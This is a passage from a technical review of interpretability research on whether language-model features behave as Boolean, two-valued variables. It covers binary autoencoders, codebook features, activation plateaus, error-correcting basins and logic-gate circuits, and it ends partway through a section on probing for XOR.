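In the paper's table, making features binary raises the loss by 25% to 100%, even though the binary autoencoder was not limited to 15 active features. The paper nevertheless concludes that there is no significant extra loss. An ordinary ReLU autoencoder had a far lower loss still at layer 14, 0.00003, but that comparison is less fair because it was under very little pressure to be sparse and may have used a great many features at once.

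A side experiment on compression gives a more intuitive measure of the loss. It stores each activation as a list of the features whose on-or-off value differs from the usual one. This list is enough to recover every on-or-off value exactly, so any error in the rebuilt activation must come from the binary autoencoder. At the standard settings, the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations was between 0.68 and 0.82, which corresponds to an angle of 35 to 47 degrees. Some of this difference may arise because the text came from a different collection than the autoencoder's training data.

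The binary dictionaries found more interpretable features everywhere except at layer 5, but a binary dictionary can produce extra features by splitting a graded one. The higher counts are therefore not evidence that the model contains more two-valued features than an ordinary autoencoder can find. Suppose a model represents temperature as a graded quantity. An ordinary dictionary needs one feature for it, with a varying strength. A binary dictionary could use three, for "above 10 degrees", "above 20 degrees" and "above 30 degrees". All three would be easy to interpret, but they would be two-valued only because the dictionary allows nothing else. The paper suggests that its method splits graded attributes in this way, and that the larger counts in later layers reflect more graded features there.

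Dictionary size can have a similar effect even without binary features. In a discussion of *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the researchers mention that a single weekday feature in a dictionary of 768 features splits into individual days in one of 49,152. The number of separate on-or-off properties a model seems to have therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size.

### Where the lost information goes

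Quirke and colleagues, whose binary dictionaries made SmolLM2 predict text worse, also examined what happened to the information that feature strengths would have carried. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which are built like sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A separate linear connection handled the linear part of the output, so the dictionary only had to explain the rest.

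When Quirke and colleagues counted every feature equally, the binary features were more interpretable than the graded ones. But the binary dictionaries contained more features that were on unusually often. In one layer of the 135-million-parameter model, the most frequent binary feature was on for over half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, whereas no graded feature was on for more than a tenth. When they weighted each feature by how often it was on, the graded dictionaries scored slightly higher. They suspect that training moved information from the weak activations of ordinary features into these very frequent ones, and say they cannot recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes.

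The one run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave a different result. The binary dictionary scored 0.88 against 0.78 on one measure of interpretability with features counted equally, and 0.80 against 0.66 with features weighted by frequency. If repeated runs confirmed this, the problem with frequent features might be specific to small models. Binary features also did better, by 1.7 to 6.6 points, at three of the four layers in a test of how well a few features can identify known concepts. That test also consists of yes-or-no questions, so the result doesn't conflict with the worse text prediction.

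A binary dictionary could perform poorly even if the model's features are two-valued. Training through a step function is difficult because a small change in the weights usually leaves the output unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Both projects used the slope of a smooth curve instead, and some of Quirke and colleagues' dictionaries ended up with many features that never switched on. Scale is also a problem, because the length of the residual stream vector varies from token to token and each transformer layer rescales its input before using it. A feature could be two-valued after rescaling and still have many different strengths in the raw activations that a dictionary is trained on.

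### Whether strength tracks meaning

A graded feature should activate more strongly when more of something is present. If a feature is instead two-valued but subject to interference, variation in its strength should be meaningless, and its weakest activations should often be false alarms. The most direct evidence on this question is a single example from Quirke and colleagues. One feature of an ordinary transcoder activated on documentation text in Python programs throughout the top 70% of its range, but on a much wider variety of text unrelated to code in the bottom 30%.

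Interference would produce weak activations in unrelated places, so the example is compatible with a two-valued feature and a threshold set too low. It is equally compatible with a direction that serves one purpose at high strength and another at low strength. Plotting the strengths would help distinguish the two explanations, because interference should produce one cluster of weak false signals and another of strong true ones. It would also help to know whether differences in strength within the top seven tenths affect what the model does, which a description of the contexts can't show.

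Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found some evidence that feature strengths affect how the model responds. They built artificial activations for GPT-2 Small from dictionary features and tested whether the model responded to them as it does to real ones. The properties that made a difference included the features' relative strengths, how rarely the features are on, and the angles between their directions. Each of their methods copied the list of strengths from a real activation. A list of which features are on therefore seems to describe an activation incompletely, even if each strength carries little meaning by itself.

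### Removing a feature and doubling it

Another way to test whether a feature's strength matters is to change it while the model runs. Jack Lindsey reported an early experiment of this kind in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which presents its contents as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting. Lindsey trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On inputs where a feature was active, he multiplied its strength by 0 or 2 and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

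Removing a feature and doubling it move its activation by the same distance in opposite directions. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, removing a feature did considerably more damage than doubling it, and dampening a feature changed the model's output almost as much as removing it.

The difference between removal and doubling is what one would expect of a Boolean feature. Once the feature is on, making it stronger should have no effect, while removing it turns it off. But a feature with no threshold at all can produce the same difference. Suppose a model has to choose between two next words, and a feature raises the score of "Tuesday" by 2 relative to the alternative. The standard formula turns this into a probability of e²/(1 + e²), or 88 percent. If "Tuesday" really is correct 88 percent of the time, the average loss changes as follows when one rescales the feature:

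| Strength multiplied by | Probability of "Tuesday" | Average loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.43 | +0.07 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.49 | +0.13 |

Removing the feature does two and a half times as much damage as doubling it, even though its effect on the score is proportional to its strength. The asymmetry comes from the way scores turn into probabilities, so Lindsey's comparison is weak evidence for Boolean features.

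A feature like this does not explain the dampening result as easily, because halving its strength in the example has only a fifth of the effect of removing it. If moderate dampening does have nearly as much effect as removal, later layers may have a threshold not far below the feature's usual strength.

The choice of dictionary also affects experiments like these. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that directions from dictionaries with fewer active features per input influence the model's output more. An average over one dictionary's features may therefore not hold for another dictionary for the same model.

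### Retraining a model to pass discrete codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, changed the model itself by inserting a codebook, a learned list of typically 10,000 vectors called codes, after the attention heads or the MLP layers. The codebook replaces each activation with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. Each code is either included in the sum or left out, with no variable strength. They then trained the whole network further to adapt it to this restriction.

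The accuracies below are for predicting the next token. The first model has one layer and learned from children's stories, and the second has 24 layers and 410 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia articles:

| Where the codes are | k | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (further training only) | – | 59.3% | 50.5% |
| Attention heads | 8 | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Attention heads | 64 | – | 48.4% |
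| MLP layers | 100 | 59.5% | 42.5% |
| MLP layers, each split into 16 groups | 64 per group | – | 48.5% |

Tamkin and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as modest. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters reached 46.8 percent accuracy on the Wikipedia text, so restricting each attention head to eight codes reduced accuracy about as much as making the model 60 percent smaller. These models were also only partly discrete. When the codes were on the attention heads, the MLP layers could still pass on graded values, and vice versa.

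Much of the accuracy depends on how much information the codes carry. Choosing 100 codes out of 10,000 conveys about 804 bits, compared with 16,384 bits in the full activation vector of 1,024 numbers. The better MLP version chooses 64 codes separately for each of 16 groups. If each group has its own 10,000 codes, that comes to nearly 8,900 bits, more than twice the 4,096 bits the same vector would hold if each number were rounded to one of 16 levels. By combining this many codes, a network can approximate graded values quite finely.

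The restriction reduces accuracy even when the task is discrete. Tamkin and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from a machine with 100 states, each of which can be followed by ten others. The ordinary network produced valid transitions 96.8 percent of the time. With codes on both the attention heads and the MLP layers, the network did so 63.7 percent of the time using one code at a time, 91.5 percent using 16 and 95.8 percent using 128. In the one-code network, many codes corresponded to particular states, and swapping in the code for another state made the network predict what would follow that state. This is good evidence that the retrained network used its codes.

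It is not evidence about the network they started from. In a further experiment, Tamkin and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the codebooks on the attention heads:

| Task | Original network | Codes, network retrained | Codes, network frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 56.2% | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| 100-state machine | 96.8% | 96.4% | 58.5% |

Adding codebooks to the frozen networks sharply reduced accuracy, which was high only after the networks were retrained. If the original networks had already been passing discrete codes, a well-trained codebook should have been able to copy them. The drop doesn't prove that the original activations were graded, because the codebooks may have been hard to train on frozen networks. But the high accuracy of the retrained models shows only that a transformer can learn to use discrete codes, not that ordinary transformers do.

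### Why a good approximation is not enough

Binary dictionaries avoid this problem because they leave the model's weights alone. But a binary description of an unchanged model can be quite accurate even if the model's activations are graded. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has no discrete levels. If we replace it with 0.75 when it is above one half and 0.25 otherwise, the average squared error is 1/48. The variance of the original quantity is 1/12, so one bit accounts for 75 percent of the variation. With four levels, the figure is about 94 percent.

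If a sparse feature is off 95 percent of the time and its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, replacing every active value with 0.5 still accounts for 74 percent of its variation. So if a model's features were graded like this, we would expect a binary dictionary that had found them all to recover about three quarters of the variation in the model's activations.

A better test is to keep the model frozen and see how much the approximation improves when each feature may take more than two values. For two-valued features, extra levels should help very little. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* includes an experiment close to this, in which several bits combine into one number that multiplies a single direction. The number of directions stays the same while the number of levels grows:

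| Levels per direction | Reconstruction loss | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0110 | 3,882 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 2,951 |
| 8 | 0.0070 | 2,170 |
| 16 | 0.0066 | 2,029 |

Going from two levels to four lowers the loss by 30 percent, and going to sixteen lowers it by 40 percent. The number of interpretable features nearly halves, as expected if the binary dictionary used several features to represent one graded quantity. Some of the improvement may come from the separate set of input weights that each additional bit adds. Two Boolean features that share a direction would also look like one feature with four levels. These measurements come from one layer of a one-billion-parameter model, but they suggest that many of its features take more than two values.

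## How language models respond to perturbed activations

Many features in language models seem to take more than two values, but later layers might still respond only to whether a value crosses a threshold. This is the second of the three conditions for a Boolean feature. To test it, researchers change an activation by a controlled amount, run the remaining layers, and measure how much a late layer or the output changes. Small changes to a normal activation have little effect, but beyond a certain size the effect grows quickly. A threshold would produce this pattern, but so would several other mechanisms.

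### Rotating an activation

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length. To change only the direction, experimenters rotate the activation. If a is the activation and d is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, a rotation by the angle α gives

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d,

which has the same length as a for every α. Rotating an activation of length 10 by 30 degrees leaves 8.7 units along the original direction and adds 5 units along the new one.

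Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, applied such rotations to an early layer of GPT-2 Small. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, where the new component is 64 percent as long as the activation. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau.

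How flat the response to small perturbations looks depends on how one measures the change. Heimersheim and Mendel mostly used KL divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence gives a step-like curve even when the perturbation comes just before the output, where no layers remain to correct it. They therefore measured the distance between activations in the last layer. This distance rose gradually before the jump, so small perturbations do affect the last layer.

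### Stable regions

Another way to find plateaus is to move from one real activation to another. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in". They recorded the activations A and B after the first layer, replaced A with A + t(B − A) for t between 0 and 1, and ran the rest of the model. As t increased, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to that of the second. They call the flat parts stable regions.

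Training produces these regions. In models with random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to t. The jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 7 billion parameters. Similar results appeared in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

In the last MLP layer, gates control how much each neuron contributes. Hundreds or thousands of these gates changed sign while an interpolation crossed one boundary between regions, so a boundary is not the threshold of a single neuron.

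The stable regions may exist partly because the vocabulary is discrete. Among random pairs of prompts, those with nearly straight curves consistently ended in the same token, and those with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. A model never receives a token halfway between "very" and "in", so training does not reward a gradual response to one. Stable regions could therefore form around tokens even if every feature computed later were graded.

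A model's output can also vary within a stable region. When a small model's activations were moved between those for two similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", its output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both prompts lie in the same region. If so, the output still changes gradually within a region. The changes may be small, since each curve is scaled to the total difference between its two prompts and so doesn't show their absolute size.

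Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each layer. The plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of the MLP layers constant during the interpolation, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations before each layer.

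This gradual build-up means a sharp response at the end of the network doesn't require a sharp threshold anywhere inside it. Suppose each layer moves a position t between A and B to 3t² − 2t³, a gentle S-shaped curve. A starting position of 0.3 becomes 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.005 after four. A starting position of 0.7 becomes 0.78, 0.88 and 0.995. Together the four layers act almost like a switch, but anything that reads the position after the first layer still gets a graded value.

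### Comparing single features with mixtures

A plateau around an activation doesn't show that the model treats its features specially. The theory of computation in superposition requires layers to remove interference while keeping true feature signals, so it predicts more specifically that a push along one feature will affect later layers more than an equally large push divided between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

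The researchers needed directions that were likely to be features. To get a direction for gender, they took matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", subtracted one activation from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. They built 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as wealth, tense and sentiment, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. These form 528 possible pairs, and the researchers kept the 318 pairs in which the two directions were almost at right angles.

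The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters:

1. Take the activations of 30 short pieces of web text in layer 2.
2. Rotate each one toward a direction and record how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moves. Use the median over the 30 texts.
3. Find the smallest angle at which this response reaches a fixed threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half of the smaller of their two maximum responses.
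4. Repeat with mixtures of the two directions in different proportions.

They then fitted the results with the formula

R(v) = F(Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p).

Here v is the perturbation, fᵢ · v is its size along feature i, wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to that feature, and F converts the total into a response. The exponent p determines how the perturbation's components along different features combine.

Suppose each of two features breaks the plateau at a strength of 1 when pushed alone. An equal mixture of strength s contains s/√2 of each, because the features are at right angles. It breaks the plateau when 2(s/√2)^p = 1, which gives s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p):

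| p | Strength at which the equal mixture breaks the plateau | Amount of each feature in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2.42 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 3.4 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| ∞ | 1.41 | 1.00 |

With p = 2, the formula adds squares, and by Pythagoras the sum depends only on the length of the perturbation. The mixture therefore breaks the plateau at the same strength as either feature alone. As p approaches infinity, only the largest part matters. The mixture has no effect until one of the features reaches 1 by itself, so each feature has an independent threshold.

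Unequal sensitivities don't change the conclusion for p = 2. If the weights are 4 and 1, the features break the plateau at strengths of 0.5 and 1, and the equal mixture breaks it at 0.63, so the mixture has more effect than the weaker feature. A sum of squares also has at most as many independent sensitivities as the activation has dimensions, so it can't single out the much larger number of features that superposition allows. To compare directions of different sensitivity, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divide the strength along each direction by the strength at which it breaks the plateau before fitting p.

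### The measured exponents

They compared the contrastive directions with two other kinds of candidate feature and three controls. The SAE directions are the 33 most active features of a sparse autoencoder. The MELBO directions come from a search for directions with the largest effect on a later layer. For the controls, they used random directions, averages of differences between unrelated activations, and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The last column applies the formula above to the mean exponent:

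| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra strength an equal mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences of unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The contrastive and SAE directions clearly differ from the controls. The MELBO result is weaker because its interval overlaps with all three controls. The differences between unrelated activations are the most useful control because they lack a shared concept but otherwise resemble the contrastive directions.

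The effect is real but small. If a contrastive direction breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, an equal mixture of two such directions breaks it at about 21.3 degrees. With independent thresholds, the mixture would break it at about 28.9 degrees. At p = 2.42, pushing both features three quarters of the way to their own breaking points is enough to break the plateau, which could not happen if each feature had a strict threshold.

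The contrastive result also held in five other models with about 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It held under changes to the layers, the source of the text, the measure of response and the threshold, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions toward random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

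The fall suggests that the measured exponent may be a lower bound. A contrastive direction only estimates a feature, and an error in the estimate mixes in other directions. The effect of such errors was measured in a small network whose features were known. The network receives thousands of binary features, two of which are on, and uses 1,024 neurons to remove random noise from them. Along the true features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models.

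The measurements are compatible with true exponents above 3 and with ones near 2.4, because nobody knows how well the contrastive directions match the features. The small network is also a poor guide to the exact numbers. It has random weights with only a few adjustable settings, and its activation function, tanh³, is almost flat near zero and so suppresses small signals by design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the network's specific values. Even with binary features and this function, mixtures needed only 12 to 15 percent more strength than pure directions, compared with 41 percent for independent thresholds.

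### What a high exponent can and cannot identify

If features have high exponents, one might find unknown features by searching for directions that maximise p. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this, but the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that p > 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

A later experiment raises some doubt about whether a direction must pass the exponent test to be a feature. Ferreira da Silva applied the test to J-lens, a method from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token, in the model Qwen3.6-27B. The J-lens directions had exponents like those of non-features, while contrastive directions in the same model passed the test. J-lens otherwise seems to work well, so the result lowered Ferreira da Silva's confidence in both J-lens and the test.

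The test also examines mainly how features behave when they start off. Random web text rarely contains Haskell code or Arabic, so rotating its activations toward those directions mostly turns on features that were off. The theory predicts plateaus for both Boolean and graded features that are off, so telling the two apart requires testing features that are already on. In a post accompanying the paper, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that they cannot directly show computation in superposition, and the exponent is even weaker evidence for Boolean features.

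*In search of natural features* (Vaintrob, 2026) reports preliminary measurements of how strongly a single MLP layer of GPT-2 Small amplifies different directions. Each direction's score is the average amplification when the signal along it is above a threshold, minus the average when the signal is below. A linear layer would score zero. Directions from sparse autoencoders scored higher than ordinary activations, and random directions scored about zero.

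Any response that curves upward, such as x², produces a positive score, even without a threshold. But most of the simple directions with high scores had negative scores at a different threshold. This suggests that the layer amplifies a signal over some range and then dampens it, producing the S-shaped response that a Boolean feature requires.

Starting from more than 100,000 tokens, Vaintrob's search for the highest-scoring directions always ended at one of four, associated with the word "the", spaces, the continuation of words, and abstract nouns. These were not ordinary features, and Vaintrob suspects that such directions work more like continuous formulas than like logic gates.

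### Basins on both sides of a boundary

Two flat regions along one feature direction, with a boundary between them, would be better evidence for a Boolean feature than a plateau on one side. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for this structure in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They rotated an activation through a full circle, passed every point through several layers, and measured how far the output moved for each small step, which they call speed. A basin is a stretch of the circle where the speed is low, with faster stretches on either side.

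On a circle drawn through two natural activations, the speed was low near each activation and high between them. The researchers call this peak a velocity barrier. For comparison, they made synthetic activations, either by sampling from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations or by shuffling each coordinate among natural activations. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared a single basin with no barrier. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with scores between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

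Synthetic activations also became more like natural ones as they passed through the network. At many layers they shrank while natural activations grew moderately, but after enough further layers both grew at a similar rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers.

To look for a feature with two basins, they studied refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They took the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests and moved activations along it. Many of the resulting maps showed two basins, one with activations from compliant answers and the other with activations from refusals. When they moved only the first token of an answer to a harmless question into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations of later tokens tended to fall in that basin too. This is close to how a two-valued feature with a threshold would behave,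 though the published maps cover only a few requests.

Activations from English, Chinese and Greek text also fell in separate basins, and the English basin was the largest. Finlayson and colleagues propose that steering, which means adding a vector to activations to change a model's behaviour, works by moving activations from one basin to another. If so, a fixed vector may fail because it leaves activations short of the target basin or pushes them past it.

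To test this, they steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. They compared this adaptive method with fixed strengths and with an oracle, which picked the best strength for each token after seeing the results. The figures are the shares of predicted tokens that were in Chinese or in another language. The rest, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language:

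| Steering strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, other | Web text, Chinese | Web text, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method beat the tuned fixed strength on both kinds of text, as the basin account predicts. Measured by Chinese tokens, it closed about 9 percent of the gap to the oracle on Wikipedia and about 41 percent on web text. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that basins play an active role in the model's computation. The result shows at least that a basin's location is useful for choosing how strongly to steer, but the oracle still did better, which suggests that the bottom of the basin is often not the best target.

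Basins may not actually attract activations. Finlayson and colleagues compare speeds between regions, so activations in a basin may spread apart less than activations elsewhere without moving closer together. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) points out that a basin in a transformer is not an attractor in the strict mathematical sense, because every layer applies a different function and there are only finitely many layers. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) looked for attractors more directly in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. Of 111 candidate directions, 9 attracted their surroundings from every side, 11 repelled them, and 91 were saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Those measurements used small slices of activation space, so they don't rule out attractors elsewhere.

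Basins belong to whole activations, which may contain hundreds of features. If two unrelated features were both Boolean and had independent thresholds, a map of the plane they span should have four basins, one for each combination of off and on. The language maps instead show three alternatives that largely exclude one another. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from autoencoder features and found weaker plateaus around them than around real activations, which is some evidence against independence. Either the autoencoder features were not the ones the model uses, or a plateau depends on which features occur together.

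### Plateaus without Boolean features

Plateaus might reflect only general robustness. A good language model should give similar predictions for similar inputs, and similar inputs produce slightly different activations. A reply to Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that plateaus follow from this robustness and from features being directions, even without superposition. Heimersheim answered that some mechanism must still correct the differences in activations, though not necessarily the one that the theory of computation in superposition describes.

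Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers in five of seven model families partly undo what the previous layer wrote. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. This kind of correction doesn't require features to be Boolean.

A model could also correct errors in a continuous feature by moving stray activations back onto a curve or surface of normal values. Both Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim and Finlayson and colleagues mention that activations may lie on such surfaces. Suppose a feature is an angle, which the model stores as a point on a circle, and later layers move any stray point to the nearest point on the circle. An experimenter interpolates in a straight line between two points and records how much of the total change in angle has happened:

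| Position along the line | Points 160° apart | Points 20° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 75% |

The distant points appear to have plateaus with a sharp boundary between them, while the nearby points give a straight line. Janiak and colleagues found the same contrast between dissimilar and similar prompts, but the feature here is continuous. The plateaus appear because the straight path between distant points cuts across the circle instead of following it. Keeping the length of the whole activation constant doesn't prevent this, because the circle may occupy only two of the activation's thousands of dimensions.

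Exponents above 2 limit this explanation somewhat. If one flat surface of normal values contained two feature directions, it would also contain their mixtures, and the model should respond to them all in the same way. If the surface were curved, or if there were several separate surfaces, the model could still respond differently to the pure directions than to their mixtures.

Even if a network's response to a feature had a true threshold, the stored value could still take more than two values. In the list-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues, for example, an attention head treats a graded number almost as a yes-or-no signal, but another part of the same network could use the exact number. A measurement at the end of the network combines the effects of every layer that reads the feature, so it can show a plateau even when some of those layers respond to the feature's strength.

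## Whether large models combine features by AND, OR and XOR

The third condition for a Boolean feature is that the network combines it with other features by logical rules. A feature that has two levels and acts through a threshold may still fail this condition, because the network may just add its effect to those of other features. The most direct test in a language model is to switch two inputs of a component on and off. Researchers have also used probes to read logical combinations from activations, and have rewritten a model's output as a sum of AND and OR terms over the words of a prompt. These last two methods can produce logical formulas even for a model that has no logic gates.

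### Telling a gate from a sum

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish AND gates, OR gates and what they call ADDER gates, which simply add their inputs. They built each one in a tiny transformer where two attention heads feed a single unit. If x is the total that arrives from the heads, the AND unit computes ReLU(x − 1), the OR unit 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and the adder ReLU(x). Each head contributes 1 when it is on, except that the adder's second head contributes 1.5. The table shows the outputs, with XOR added for comparison:

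| Inputs on | AND | OR | Adder | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

An experimenter can test a gate in two ways. "Noising" starts with both inputs on and turns one off, which turns off an AND gate but has no effect on an OR gate. "Denoising" starts with both inputs off and turns one on, which has no effect on an AND gate but fully activates an OR gate. An adder responds to both. Chen and colleagues therefore label a connection AND if it matters only under noising, OR if it matters only under denoising, and ADDER if it matters under both. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme. XOR also responds to both interventions, so an experimenter using this scheme would mistake it for an adder unless they also switched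 both inputs at once.

The result also depends on where the experimenter measures the effect. Suppose two inputs each add 6 to the score of one next word relative to a single alternative. The rest of the prompt sets the starting score, and the final softmax turns the total into a probability:

| Inputs on | Score, first prompt | Probability | Score, second prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
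| Neither | −9 | 0.01% | −3 | 4.7% |
| One | −3 | 4.7% | 3 | 95.3% |
| Both | 3 | 95.3% | 9 | 99.99% |

The inputs add in both prompts, but the probabilities make them look like an AND gate in the first and an OR gate in the second. The expression in the last row of the earlier table is zero for the scores in both prompts, but for the probabilities it is 0.86 in the first and −0.86 in the second.

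Measuring the output with KL divergence does not solve the problem. In the second prompt, turning off one input gives a divergence of 0.05 and turning off both gives 3.05, which looks like an OR gate. A plateau in the later layers can have a similar effect. It is safer to measure the component that receives the two inputs, before later layers transform its signal.

### Gates in GPT-2 Small

Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 Small on three tasks. In the main task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other two were completing a range of years with a later year and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject. They counted a connection as "on" when it carried its activation from the normal prompt and "off" when it carried its activation from a slightly altered prompt, such as one with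 a different name.

Chen and colleagues used three existing methods to find the circuit for each task, the set of connections that matter for it. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal has a large enough effect. EAP estimates these effects from gradients, and EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. They ran each method with both noising and denoising.

To check the labels, they removed one or two connections of the same type into the same component and measured the change in KL divergence. They repeated this 30 times for each component on the task with the names. For AND connections, removing two had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. For ADDER connections, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

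Some of this follows from the sorting, because a connection was labeled OR only if removing it alone had little effect. The example above also shows that two additive inputs can look like an OR gate when the model is confident. The AND result is harder to explain this way, because removing two equal contributions to a word's score from the unaltered model always changes the KL divergence at least twice as much as removing one. The final softmax therefore can't make such a sum look like an AND gate, though a threshold in some later layer could.

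One of the AND gates involves an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word after it. In the circuit that Chen and colleagues recovered, the induction head needs input from both a head that detects that a word has appeared before and a head that passes along information about the preceding word. They found that AND gates typically join components with different functions, while OR gates almost always join components that have the same function and can substitute for each other. For example, several induction heads feed the heads that stop the model from repeating "John".

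This is evidence that a component needs two inputs, but not that the inputs are Boolean. Attention heads multiply vectors, and a product of two graded values is also zero when either value is zero. Chen and colleagues replaced whole activations and did not test the intermediate values that could distinguish a product from an AND gate. Each connection they studied also carries the entire output of an attention head or MLP layer, which may contain many features.

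The proportions of the gates depend heavily on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also found few AND connections, so most of its circuit was additive. With all three methods, ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

Even the equal numbers of AND and OR connections under ACDC may come from the procedure. Chen and colleagues gave the noising and denoising circuits about the same number of connections, because otherwise many additive connections would get the wrong label. But if each circuit has 100 connections and they share 40, the method will find 60 AND connections and 60 OR connections whatever the model computes. The results are therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of GPT-2 Small works by logic.

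Repeated runs of EdgePruning give some further evidence of interchangeable connections. When several connections can do the same job, a search based on noising needs to keep only one, and which one it keeps may be arbitrary. With circuits of 1,000 connections on the task with the names, the runs differed by about 90 more connections under noising alone than under the combined method. Part of that difference could instead arise because the combined method averages two sets of results, which tends to reduce random variation.

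### An XOR that a probe can read

A linear probe can't detect the XOR of two features if their contributions to the activation simply add. Suppose the activation is a constant vector, plus a vector u if A is true, plus a vector v if B is true. The probe's scores for "both" and "neither" then have the same total as its scores for "only A" and "only B", so no threshold can separate the first pair from the second. The probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which is 75 percent accuracy if they are equally common.

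In 2024 Sam Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained the word "not", and recorded activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. A probe on these activations could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. The model has no obvious use for this information, and Marks got similar results with other pairs of unrelated features.

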